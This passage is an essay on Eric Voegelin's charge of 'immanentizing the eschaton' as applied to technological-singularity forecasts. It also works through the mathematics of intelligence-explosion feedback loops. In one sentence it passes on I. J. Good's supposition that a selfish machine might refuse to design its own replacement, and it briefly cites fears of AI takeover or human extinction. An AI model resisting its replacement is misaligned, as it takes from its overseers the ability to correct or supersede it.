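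Joachim of Fiore broke with this view in the twelfth century by dividing history into three ages, one for each person of the Trinity. The age of the Father belonged to laymen and the age of the Son to priests. The age of the Spirit would belong to monks, who would live in spiritual perfection without needing the sacraments. Joachim calculated that the second age would end in 1260. Matthew's gospel counts 42 generations from Abraham to Christ, so Joachim gave the age of the Son 42 generations too, at thirty years each.

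Voegelin found four ideas in Joachim that he thought still governed modern politics: a third and final age, a leader who opens it, a prophet who understands the whole course of history, and a brotherhood of perfected people who need no institutions. He saw the third age in Auguste Comte's theological, metaphysical and scientific stages, and in Karl Marx's sequence of primitive communism, class society and final communism. He also saw the brotherhood in Marx's prediction that the state would wither away. Hitler's "Third Reich" was a special case. Nazi propagandists took the name from a book by Arthur Moeller van den Bruck, who had come across the symbol while editing Dostoevsky in German.

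The idea of a fulfilment within history developed in stages. Joachim still expected the Spirit to enter the world from outside. By the eighteenth century, believers in progress expected people to improve the world without that help, and Voegelin used the word "secularization" only for this later stage.

Some of these parallels are weak, because any story with a past, a present and a future has three parts. Voegelin asserts descent from Joachim's scheme more often than he documents it, and he counts even the textbook division of history into ancient, medieval and modern periods as a descendant.

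### The mistake about history

Voegelin's philosophical argument doesn't depend on that line of descent. It relies on the Greek concept of *eidos*, the form or essence that makes something the kind of thing it is. A botanist can say what an acorn is growing into because other acorns have already become oaks. We have no completed histories to compare with ours, which extends into an unknown future. Voegelin concluded that people cannot experience the course of history as a whole, so nobody can know its essence or meaning.

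Voegelin thought Christians could speak of a final fulfilment without making this mistake because they placed it beyond nature and held it by faith. The mistake is to treat this object of faith as a fact about the observable world. He wrote, "Such an immanentist hypostasis of the eschaton, however, is a theoretical fallacy." To hypostatize an idea is to treat it as if it were a thing.

Voegelin distinguished three forms of the error by which part of the Christian hope people had kept. That hope has two parts: a pilgrim's movement towards a goal, and the goal itself, a state of perfection. Progressivists such as Denis Diderot kept the movement but were vague about where it ended. Utopians kept the perfect state but were vague about how to reach it. Voegelin excused Thomas More, who knew that his Utopia was unrealizable, but counted later campaigns to abolish war, or fear and want, as examples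 of the error. Marxists kept both parts and set out to transform human nature by revolution.

The second form of the charge is broader than Voegelin's argument about the *eidos*, which applies only to people who claim to know where history as a whole is going. A person may work to abolish war without believing that peace is the purpose of history, much as a doctor may work to abolish smallpox.

### What Voegelin meant by gnosticism

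Voegelin thought the fallacy was elementary, so he had to explain why intelligent people had kept committing it for seven centuries. He answered that they wanted certainty, and Christian faith, as he described it, gives very little of that. The old gods have gone from the world, and the believer's only link with the remaining one is trust in things unseen. As Christianity spread, it drew in more people who could not bear this uncertainty and looked for a firmer hold on God. Voegelin called this firmer hold *gnosis*, the Greek for knowledge, and the movements that offered it gnostic.

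Voegelin divided gnosis into three kinds, based on intellect, emotion and will. Hegel's was intellectual, because he claimed to penetrate the mystery of existence by thought. Sect leaders who felt God living inside them had the emotional kind. Comte, Marx and Hitler relied on the will, since they proposed to redeem society by action. Voegelin also counted "scientism", the expectation that science will bring salvation, among the strongest gnostic movements of his day.

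Voegelin thought people who held such beliefs would build with enormous energy, because they believed their salvation depended on it, and he credited this motive with much of the West's material success. But he thought the same effort drained the life of the spirit, which he believed social order depends on. He thought the process would reach its limit when one activist sect took control of a whole civilisation, which is how he defined totalitarianism.

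The word "gnosticism" fits badly. The ancient Gnostics of the second and third centuries mostly taught that an inferior god had made the material world and that knowledge would free the divine spark trapped in the human body. Unlike Marx, they wanted to leave the world rather than change it. Voegelin admitted that gnosis does not by itself lead to theories of history, and he added a second cause, the confidence of a growing medieval society that no longer wanted to believe that the world was in its old age. Joachim, who awaited a new age on earth, is easier to describe as an apocalyptic writer than as a Gnostic.

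The ancient meaning of "Gnosticism" suits one part of futurism better than it suits Marx. People who hope to upload their minds often regard the body as something to escape, and they may believe this without any theory of history.

### From Buckley's buttons to *Illuminatus!*

William F. Buckley, the founder of the conservative magazine *National Review*, turned Voegelin's sentence into the slogan "Don't let them immanentize the eschaton!" According to RealClearReligion's *Immanentize the Eschaton!* (2012), he had it printed on T-shirts and buttons. *Voegelin and our Technological Moment*, an essay by the Lutheran pastor Joshua Pauling in VoegelinView, reports that members of Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative student group, wore the buttons in the 1960s.

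The slogan changed Voegelin's claim. In RealClearReligion's retelling, Voegelin explained that politics turns totalitarian when people bring the Christian fulfilment into the world. In the book, he says that this step gives rise to "the problem of an eidos in history", a philosophical confusion. He did think the confusion could end in totalitarian rule, but he argued for that separately. The slogan's "them" also turned an error that anyone might make into something the other side was doing.

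The New Republic's *The "Liberal Fascism" Fallacy (a.k.a, Conservatives Immanentize The Eschaton)* complains that Buckley's circle used Voegelin's charge as a unified theory of evil, which let them treat liberals and communists as a single enemy. Voegelin had encouraged this somewhat by calling liberalism a step toward Marxism. But he disliked political labels, and the political scientist Dante Germino, in his foreword to the book's 1987 edition, warned against reading it as a conservative tract.

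The phrase then passed to the counterculture. Robert Shea and Robert Anton Wilson's *Illuminatus!* novels (1975) start with a mock prophecy and then the line "It was the year when they finally immanentized the Eschaton" (quoted from Random House Books' *The Illuminatus! Trilogy*). Techgnosis' *Raw Rah Rah* identifies this as the ultimate aim of the Illuminati, the secret society behind the novels' many conspiracies. Their leaders plan a massacre at a rock festival in Bavaria because they believe the energy released by so many deaths will make them immortal. By 2003, Charles Stross could give the name "the Eschaton" to the superhuman machine in his novel *Singularity Sky*, which tells people that it is not their god, and expect readers to enjoy the joke.

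Some Christians dislike the slogan for a different reason. Ten days before the 2012 presidential election, a writer at RealClearReligion wondered whether immanentizing the eschaton was exactly what Christian citizens should be doing. In the Lord's Prayer, after all, Christians ask for God's will to be done on earth as it is in heaven.

### Löwith and the Catholic Catechism

Karl Löwith, a German philosopher exiled by the Nazis, reached a similar conclusion three years before Voegelin. His *Meaning in History* (1949) works backwards from the nineteenth-century historian Jacob Burckhardt through Marx, Hegel and Voltaire to Joachim, Augustine and the Bible. Löwith argued that modern philosophies of history rest on a biblical expectation of fulfilment, though the philosophers no longer believe in it. The Greeks, who thought that events moved in cycles, had not asked what history was for. In Löwith's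 reading of *The Communist Manifesto*, the proletariat plays the part of the chosen people and the revolution that of the last judgement.

Löwith was less interested than Voegelin in diagnosing a spiritual illness. He thought the modern belief in progress was a confusion of two older outlooks, since it took its forward direction from Christianity and its confinement to this world from the pagans. His argument is mainly about where an idea came from. People can inherit a question from theology and still answer it correctly, so a critic needs more than Löwith's history to show that a forecast is wrong.

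The Catholic Church makes a stricter version of the objection than the slogan does. Paragraph 676 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, published by the American bishops' conference, teaches that the Antichrist's deception begins to take shape whenever people claim to "realize within history that messianic hope which can only be realized beyond history". The church rejects even modified forms of this error, which it calls millenarianism, and especially the "intrinsically perverse" political form, secular messianism. The phrase "intrinsically perverse" draws on a 1937 encyclical in which Pope Pius XI condemned atheistic communism.

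The Catechism's next paragraph applies the same rule to the church itself. It teaches that God's kingdom will come only through God's victory over evil, not through the church's gradual triumph in history. The Catechism therefore excludes the postmillennialists' hope as well as the Marxists'.

The test in paragraph 676 of the Catechism is whether someone claims to fulfil the messianic hope, and curing diseases or building clever machines isn't such a claim. Paragraph 675 describes a false messianism in which man glorifies himself in place of God. A laboratory that predicts superhuman intelligence by a certain year has not claimed anything like this, though one that promises its machine will bring final deliverance from suffering and death comes much closer.

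### Blumenberg's defence of progress

Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, wrote the most thorough reply to Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He objected that "secularization" works like an accusation of theft. An accuser should be able to identify the stolen property, show who owned it and explain how it changed hands. Blumenberg thought Löwith had done none of this for the idea of progress, and had shown only that two ideas about the future looked alike.

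Christian eschatology and the idea of progress don't look much alike. An eschatological event breaks into history from outside and has nothing in common with what came before, whereas a believer in progress takes something already happening and extends it into the future. Belief in progress is also hopeful, while by the third century Christians such as Tertullian were praying for the end to be delayed, which makes eschatology an unlikely source for it.

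Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to more ordinary origins. Astronomers needed observations taken over many lifetimes, so they came to see knowledge as the work of successive generations. Writers in seventeenth-century France argued over whether modern authors could surpass the ancients, and some decided that they could. Progress at first meant improvement in particular fields like these. It grew into a theory of all history because Christianity had accustomed people to asking what history as a whole was about, and they expected whatever replaced Christianity to answer the same question. Blumenberg used the term "reoccupation" for this process, in which people extend a new idea to answer a question inherited from an older one.

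He also reversed Voegelin's history. The modern age, he wrote, was the second overcoming of Gnosticism. Augustine made the first attempt by blaming evil on human sin rather than on a bad creator. Late medieval theologians undid his work by describing a God so free and unpredictable that people could no longer rely on the world he had made. Modern people responded by securing their own lives through science and work.

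By Blumenberg's test, Vinge's method belongs to progress, even though the event he predicts resembles an eschaton. He reached the singularity by extending a trend in computer hardware, which is how a believer in progress reasons. He expected the trend to lead to a break after which the old rules no longer hold, which is how eschatological writers describe the end. But the break still comes from inside history, as a result of work that engineers are already doing. Reoccupation is the better charge against futurists who start with computer chips and end with an explanation of the universe.

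### Kelsen's attack and Voegelin's second thoughts

Hans Kelsen, the legal philosopher who helped write Austria's 1920 constitution, had supervised Voegelin's doctorate in Vienna. In 1954 he sent Voegelin a 125-page typescript criticising the book. According to VoegelinView's *The Kelsen Voegelin Controversies*, Voegelin replied courteously but was shocked by the typescript's tone and content.

Kelsen, in *A New Science of Politics*, defends what Voegelin had attacked as "positivism", the principle of describing and explaining the world from experience without appealing to theology. He argues that social scientists can determine whether a policy serves a given end, but cannot prove that an ultimate end is right. In his view, metaphysicians who claim to do better offer either values specific enough to apply, which reflect the society they happen to live in, or values so empty that they could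 justify any regime. Kelsen thought that such claims become popular when wars and revolutions shake a social order and people want an absolute justification for it, and he treated Voegelin's book as a symptom of this.

Kelsen also disputed Voegelin's history. Voegelin had presented the English Puritans as gnostic revolutionaries who divided mankind into two warring worlds. Kelsen replied that the division of the world in the 1950s came from the Russian Revolution and had nothing to do with the Puritans. He later expanded his reply into a book, *Secular Religion*, arguing that a theory without a god is not a religion, however many parallels a critic can find. He withdrew the book when it was already in proofs and had to repay the publisher. It was published in 2012, long after his death.

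Kelsen's argument is strongest against Voegelin's positive beliefs. A reader without faith has no reason to accept that man has a supernatural destiny, or that society falls apart when people forget it. But an empiricist like Kelsen had good reason to agree with Voegelin's claim about the *eidos*. If knowledge comes from experience, and nobody has experienced the whole of history, then nobody knows what the whole of history means.

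Other critics examine Voegelin's politics. Dyzenhaus (2025), in *‘Immanentizing the Eschaton’*, points out that Voegelin wrote a book in 1936 supporting Austria's authoritarian state. Dyzenhaus also complains that Voegelin applied the gnostic label "promiscuously" to anyone who wanted to change human nature, including Stalinists, Nazis and liberals. Voegelin later said he had seen authoritarian rule as the best defence of democracy against radical ideologists, an explanation Dyzenhaus finds astonishing. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold, who edited Kelsen's typescript for publication, is also hostile, and calls Voegelin's position an "authoritarian political theology" in the subtitle of *Does the political order need a spiritual foundation?* (Arnold, 2013). But in his preface to Kelsen's reply, Arnold grants that Voegelin's position was far more compatible with democracy than that of the former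 Nazi jurist Carl Schmitt. Voegelin's record is a reason to be wary when he calls liberals gnostics, but it doesn't settle whether the meaning of history is knowable.

Voegelin came to think that "gnosticism" explained too little. In autobiographical interviews recorded in 1973, he stood by the term but said a fuller account of modern ideologies needed other sources too, including Jewish and Christian apocalyptic, Neoplatonism, alchemy and magic. The scholar Eugene Webb recalled him saying in 1978 that he would probably not use the word if he were starting again. Voegelin also revised his larger historical account in *The Ecumenic Age* (1974), reporting that scribes in ancient Mesopotamia and Egypt had already arranged all of history in a single line leading up to their own rulers. If so, the practice was older than Christianity and thousands of years older than Joachim.

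### A diagnosis and a forecast

Whether Vinge's forecast comes true does not settle whether Voegelin's charge fits it. If engineers build a machine far more intelligent than any person, and it designs a better one, Vinge will have been right about the event, but Voegelin could still say that it did not complete history or reveal what history was for. If no such machine ever appears, Vinge will have been wrong, but an incorrect forecast is a different kind of mistake from the fallacy Voegelin described.

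The separation isn't perfect, because Voegelin made two further claims that can conflict with a forecast. One is a prediction, although an undated one, that attempts at earthly fulfilment will end in oppression. There were terrible examples of this in the twentieth century, but it isn't a general law. Many American abolitionists in the 1830s hoped they were preparing the world for the millennium, and they helped to end slavery.

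The other claim is about human nature. In a 1953 review of Hannah Arendt's book on totalitarianism, Voegelin wrote that a "change of nature" is a contradiction in terms, and that tampering with the nature of a thing destroys the thing. Marx expected a revolution to produce new people, which Voegelin thought was magic. But experiments can test whether technology can produce a greater intelligence. Voegelin might have answered that the result would no longer be a human being. Vinge would have agreed, since he called the period after the singularity the Post-Human Era.

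### Fyodorov, Teilhard, Vinge and Kurzweil

To fit Voegelin's charge, a futurist should be moving into this world a hope that used to lie beyond it, and should claim to know the meaning of history. Voegelin feared the political programmes of people who did this, but a programme is not strictly necessary to the charge, since his progressivists had none as a group.

| | Translates a transcendent hope | Claims to know history's meaning | Has a political programme |
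|---|---|---|---|
| Fyodorov | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teilhard de Chardin | In part | Yes | Hardly |
| Vinge | No | No | No |
| Kurzweil | In part | Yes | Hardly |

The charge best fits Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903. He distinguished the "transcendent" resurrection that God would impose from an "immanent" one that people could carry out themselves, and he thought they had a duty to choose the second. He argued that biblical prophecies of doom were warnings, like Jonah's to Nineveh, which repented and survived. If humanity united to raise its ancestors, he thought, there need be no last judgement. Under his programme, armies would stop fighting and learn to control the weather, the Russian tsar would lead the work, and the resurrected generations would settle on other planets because the earth could not hold them all.

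Fyodorov fits Voegelin's psychological account less well. He was a devout Orthodox Christian who believed that God acts through human beings, and he did not claim that the outcome was certain, since people might refuse the task.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit from whom Tipler borrowed the name Omega Point, is a harder case. Teilhard taught that matter evolves towards greater complexity and consciousness. He thought human minds were now forming a layer around the planet, the "noosphere", and would eventually converge on a final unity. VoegelinView's *Voegelin Among the Machines* calls this "Christianity v. 2.0" and an immanentised eschaton, which people would bring about by extending their nervous systems through electronic networks.

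The description partly fits Teilhard. He did claim to know the direction of all history, and he claimed it as a scientist, which is the confusion Voegelin described. But in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), he argued that Omega was more than a product of evolution. He thought it must already exist outside the process it attracts, or it would perish with the universe. He identified it with Christ, so the end he hoped for, union with a God beyond the world, was not wholly worldly. The Vatican still warned Catholics in 1962 of ambiguities and serious errors in his books. Teilhard also wanted the human race to unite and spend more on research, but he founded no movement to bring this about.

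The same essay claims that later writers such as Tipler removed the Christian elements from Teilhard's terms to conceal where they came from. That can't be true of Tipler, who announced that the Omega Point was God.

The charge doesn't fit Vinge. He mentions immortality, but he doesn't present the singularity as the fulfilment of a religious hope, and he thinks it might end in extinction. Like Joachim, he divides the past into eras, but he never says what purpose they serve, and he expects people to be unable to understand the next one. Vinge said he could see only a few decades ahead, whereas Joachim's prophet could see the whole course of history. The practical proposals in Vinge's essay are research projects, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

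Kurzweil makes the central mistake Voegelin describes. *The Singularity Is Near* divides history since the big bang into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally the waking of the universe, which he calls its destiny. None of this follows from the improvement of computer chips, since a person could accept all his graphs of falling prices and rising speeds and still think the universe has no destiny.

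Kurzweil shares the older hope as well. He has kept boxes of his dead father's letters and music because he expects AI to use them to recreate something like the man. This is a modest, private version of the resurrection Fyodorov wanted for everyone. Kurzweil also writes that evolution moves towards the qualities that religions ascribe to God, such as unlimited knowledge and creativity, without ever quite reaching them. He is a progressivist in Voegelin's scheme because he has a clear idea of the movement but describes no final state. Like most progressivists, he proposes no revolution. He expects inventors and markets to bring about the change, and he helped found Singularity University to teach business leaders about the technologies involved.

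Kurzweil's case also shows that Voegelin's charge has little bearing on whether a forecast is sound. If Kurzweil cut the epochs from his book, the charge would mostly no longer apply, but his predictions about machine intelligence would be as strong or as weak as before.

### The charge against technology today

Some of Voegelin's readers now think the true believers in an earthly eschaton are in Silicon Valley rather than among political revolutionaries. The sociologist Paul O'Connor argues in *Technological Religions*, published in VoegelinView, that today's political movements offer blame and nostalgia, whereas communists and fascists offered a new world. He finds that kind of belief at technology companies, whose leaders promise limitless abundance, an end to disease and freedom from work within a few years.

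O'Connor argues that this is happening now because computers extend memory, communication and reasoning, which people have long associated with the soul. Earlier machines extended the body's powers, and he notes that nobody worshipped the steam engine or proposed to merge their consciousness with such machines. His clearest example is Way of the Future, a church founded in 2017 by Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, to worship a godhead based on artificial intelligence. It closed in 2021 and reopened two years later.

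Voegelin's charge fits Levandowski's church, which itself uses the word "worship", but it doesn't carry over to everyone who expects superhuman machines. Several of the promises O'Connor lists, such as new drugs and a personal tutor for every child, are claims about products, and they could come true without fulfilling history. He defines the singularity as the merging of human and machine intelligence, which is Kurzweil's version and leaves out the takeover that worried Vinge. He is least persuasive when he calls totalitarian control a "necessary outcome" of forcing people to fit an artificial ideal, since a company that overpromises may be engaging in ordinary commercial behaviour.

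Pauling makes a narrower and better case in his essay. He discusses groups such as the Terasem Movement, which hopes to rebuild a dead person's consciousness from a "mindfile" of collected data. He objects that they reduce the Christian hope of bodily resurrection to the survival of information. His objection is to the hope itself, and it would stand even if the technology worked.

The mathematician John Lennox makes a similar argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose *Homo Deus* (2015) predicted that humanity would next pursue immortality, lasting happiness and godlike powers. In *2084* (2020), Lennox answers that Christianity already offers eternal life, through a God who became man rather than through people becoming gods. But Voegelin's full charge doesn't fit Harari well. Harari was predicting what people would attempt, he warned that the attempt might leave most of them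 economically useless, and he doesn't believe that history has a purpose. His prediction that other people will try to immanentize the eschaton is closer to Voegelin's position than to Marx's.

The investor Peter Thiel has made a similar accusation against people who warn of catastrophe. O'Connor names him among the influential people who have drawn on Kurzweil's ideas. In a 2015 essay for the religious magazine *First Things*, Thiel wrote that the kingdom of heaven is partly achievable in the present and that science and technology are natural allies of this hope. This is the kind of hope that Buckley's slogan warned against. In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist. According to newspapers that obtained recordings, he argued that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising safety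 through a global government that halts science. He gave as examples the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

Thiel's argument draws on the First Letter to the Thessalonians, where sudden destruction comes while people are saying "peace and safety". This argument differs from Voegelin's charge. Voegelin accused people of promising a paradise on earth, and Yudkowsky's main demand is that companies stop building something he thinks will be fatal. A person can want to prevent a catastrophe without having any opinion about the goal of history. The Catechism's warning about hopes that belong beyond history applies more directly to Thiel's own 2015 essay.

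## The feedback loop behind the forecast, and whether anything becomes infinite

In most religious teaching about the last days, God causes the end, and believers do not have to explain how he does it. In the singularity forecast, the cause is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. Such a loop can keep accelerating, grow steadily or slow to a stop, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next. People can write that dependence as an equation and try to measure it.

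### Good's machine that designs machines

I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the printed version of an IBM lecture, six years before his famous 1965 paper. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better machine. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. Good thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

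Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a "critical size", and then the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sets out the steps. Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design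 its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

Good (1965) joked about the religious overtones in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, writing that if the machines gave sensible political advice from sufficiently impressive boxes, people would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*, the god whom Greek dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to resolve the plot. He added that man would probably construct this god "in his own image", reversing the Genesis account in which God creates man. The paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, which is a promise of rescue by something engineers have to design and pay for.

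An ultraintelligent machine can presumably improve on the one people built, but Good's definition does not settle by how much, or how long the next improvement will take, which leaves a gap in the argument. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives an example in which each generation gains half as much intelligence as the one before. The improvements never stop, yet the machine never exceeds twice its original intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's central question is what return a machine gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent.

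### When growth reaches infinity

Let W be the ability of the machine and dW/dt the speed at which it improves. In the simplest case, a machine twice as able improves twice as fast:

dW/dt = W

The solution is exponential growth, W = W₀eᵗ, where W₀ is the starting level. W doubles every 0.69 units of time forever. It becomes enormous but remains finite at every date.

Now suppose that each improvement helps slightly more than this, so that doubling W more than doubles the speed:

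dW/dt = W^(1+a), with a greater than 0

Dividing both sides by W^(1+a) and adding up the changes from the start gives

W = (W₀^(−a) − at)^(−1/a)

The bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(aW₀^a), when W becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. If a is negative, returns diminish, and the machine keeps improving but by a smaller and smaller percentage.

The table compares three machines that all start at W = 1.

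| Time | Diminishing returns (a = −0.5) | Exponential (a = 0) | Slightly increasing returns (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 30.25 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 9.9 | 35.4 | 19,930 | 10^20 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | infinite |

At time 1, an observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell whether the second or the third machine was heading for infinity.

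The infinity is easiest to see when a = 1. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, from 4 to 8 an eighth, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. McKenna's timewave worked on the same principle. In Walsh's example, the gains shrink instead of the waiting times.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If ability A grows at the rate A log A, then A = A₀^(eᵗ), a double exponential. Starting from 10, it passes 500 at time 1, 24 million at time 2 and 10^20 at time 3, but it is finite at every date. Economists' models usually exclude this kind of growth because they make the rate of improvement a power of A, so in those models any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity.

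Ord focuses mainly on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. Each trip includes training the new system, testing it and putting it to work. If a trip takes at least a week, at most about fifty fit into a year, and fifty finite improvements add up to a finite improvement. W can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for their own models, in which any fixed delay before an improvement takes effect, however short, prevents the infinity, although growth can still be doubly exponential.

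Few people who use these equations expect anything to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. Most expect the model to stop matching reality before the critical date, as exponential models of animal populations do when food runs short. A curve with a singularity could still describe much of the growth before that point well, and a machine that improved ten-billion-fold before the equation failed would be enough for Good's argument.

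### Kurzweil and Moravec compare equations

Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec worked through this problem by email in 1999, and Kurzweil included the exchange in his 2002 dialogue with More. Kurzweil's model related V, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Leaving out the constants, this gives dW/dt = W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

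Kurzweil's historical data showed faster than exponential growth, with computing power per dollar doubling every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. To explain this, he added the money spent on computers to his model. That spending was also growing exponentially, which gave dW/dt = eᵗW. He called the result a double exponential.

The solution he printed is not a double exponential. It has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which simplifies to b^(cdt²), an exponential of t squared, because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. The equation he set up does have a double exponential as its solution, so he seems to have made a mistake in solving it. Neither function ever becomes infinite, but they differ greatly. At time 5, e^(t²) is about 70 billion, while the true solution, starting from W = 1, is about 10^64. The mistake doesn't affect his forecasts, because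 he took them from a curve fitted to the data, and that curve is a double exponential.

Moravec thought even this was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. A sorting method that halves the work and a circuit design that doubles the gates on a chip together give four times the power. So he proposed that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge, V = e^W. If W starts at zero, it becomes infinite at t = 1.

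Moravec conceded that new inventions often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effects. The two men agreed that V = e^W was too optimistic and V = W too pessimistic, and Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce an infinity. To his surprise, V = W² was enough. Kurzweil had a modest way of getting there: if the power of each computer grows in proportion to knowledge and the resources devoted to computing do too, then total computing power is W times W. He added 1 to the rate, so that knowledge could start from nothing:

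dW/dt = W² + 1

The solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.571. At t = 1.5, W is about 14, and at t = 1.57 it is more than 1,250. If the equation had W in place of W², W would be about 3.8 at t = 1.57.

Moravec found the region between W and W² hard to analyse, but the general formula above covers most of it. Any power of W greater than 1 leads to infinity in a finite time, even W^1.01, which takes 100 units of time from a start of 1. The formula doesn't cover Ord's A log A, which is above A but eventually below every power of A greater than 1.

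Kurzweil concluded that a "rather subtle difference" in assumptions separates the singularity as a wall from the singularity as a surge. He treated the surge as the conservative view, and supposed that in the case of a wall, the formulas would stop applying just short of infinity. The algebra alone can't show which to expect, so someone has to measure how strongly knowledge feeds back into its own growth. Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec had done that.

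### The day world population was due to become infinite

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, measured a feedback of this kind for people instead of machines. *Science* published their paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", in November 1960.

They began with fruit flies in milk bottles, whose numbers level off because crowding makes survival harder. Humans can communicate, they argued, so they form coalitions, and a large population may cope with nature better than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population N. This is the equation with a above 0 again, and its solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found:

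N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The paper's formula corresponds to a value of about 1.01 for a in the earlier equation. Each doubling of the population would take about half the time that remained, and the formula gave an infinite population in late 2026. The paper predicted that its authors' great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death."

The precision was partly a joke. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* suggests he chose the day for that reason. Time reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population. To prevent the event it predicted, von Foerster's article proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate by about half, perhaps with heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

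The forecast did well for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 Umpleby reported in *Science* that world population was "still ahead of schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that it was still ahead in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence between the forecast and the actual population to about 2000. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

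| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

When 13 November 2026 arrived, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the total population did. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. By 1990 the formula required 2.7% and the actual rate was under 2%, although the total was still above the predicted curve. The forecast assumed a loop in which more people produce better technology, which supports more people. Technology and food supplies kept improving, but they no longer sped up population growth, because parents whose children were likely to survive, and who no longer depended on them in old age, chose to have fewer.

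Von Foerster's curve failed even though he had a mechanism, two thousand years of data and a close fit. This should trouble defenders of the singularity who appeal to a mechanism and a measured trend. But the failure had an identifiable cause, and anyone who watched the birth rate could see it coming decades before the predicted date.

The same failure gives some people a reason to expect the loop to start again. Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that technology advanced with the number of people available to think about it, so the slowdown in population growth cancelled a singularity that had been on its way. AI might restart the loop by letting people turn money into researchers directly, since a company can buy more chips even if parents don't want larger families.

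### Exponential growth has no last day

In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge said several times that his singularity "does not imply that anything become 'infinite'", and admitted that the word's greatest weakness was probably that it suggested otherwise. He had chosen "singularity" to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. He liked a commentator's alternative, "the transcendence", though he saw that people might associate it with religious transformations. Good had been just as careful, and a note to his 1962 essay defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that has happened before in any science.

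Walsh points out that the function 1/(1 − t) has a singularity at t = 1, but many proponents of the technological singularity argue only for growth like 2ᵗ, which has none. He adds that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, because the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

An exponential curve has no special date that could correspond to an eschaton, because its shape is the same everywhere. The "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says slow growth turns explosive, moves when the graph's vertical scale changes. Forecasters who rely on exponential growth have to get their date from something else, usually a threshold such as the point when $1,000 buys as much computing as a human brain performs. Passing that threshold might matter a great deal, but growth continues afterwards exactly as before.

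Only the curves that reach infinity have an end built into them, and most people who use them don't believe the growth will become infinite. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford told Vinge in 1998 that a simple "resistive term" removes any singularity, and that there is always such a term. It can be too small to notice at first, then grow until it flattens the curve. Vinge answered that it would be interesting to see what the resistance turned out to be, since some supposed barriers might only be misconceptions.

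### Harder tasks and slow institutions

In the 1998 exchange, Robin Hanson and Max More each proposed something that would slow the feedback loop. Hanson argued that improvements get harder because engineers make the easy ones first, whereas people who imagine an engineer repeatedly making itself 1% smarter tend to assume that each step is equally difficult. Teachers likewise begin with the most valuable ideas, so later years of schooling add less. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for decades without accelerating, and computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up the improvement of chips, because chips had become harder to design.

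Hanson also distinguished a one-time gain from faster growth. If AI makes certain calculations ten times cheaper, the economy gets a one-time gain, but it will not necessarily grow faster from then on unless each gain makes the next one easier to get.

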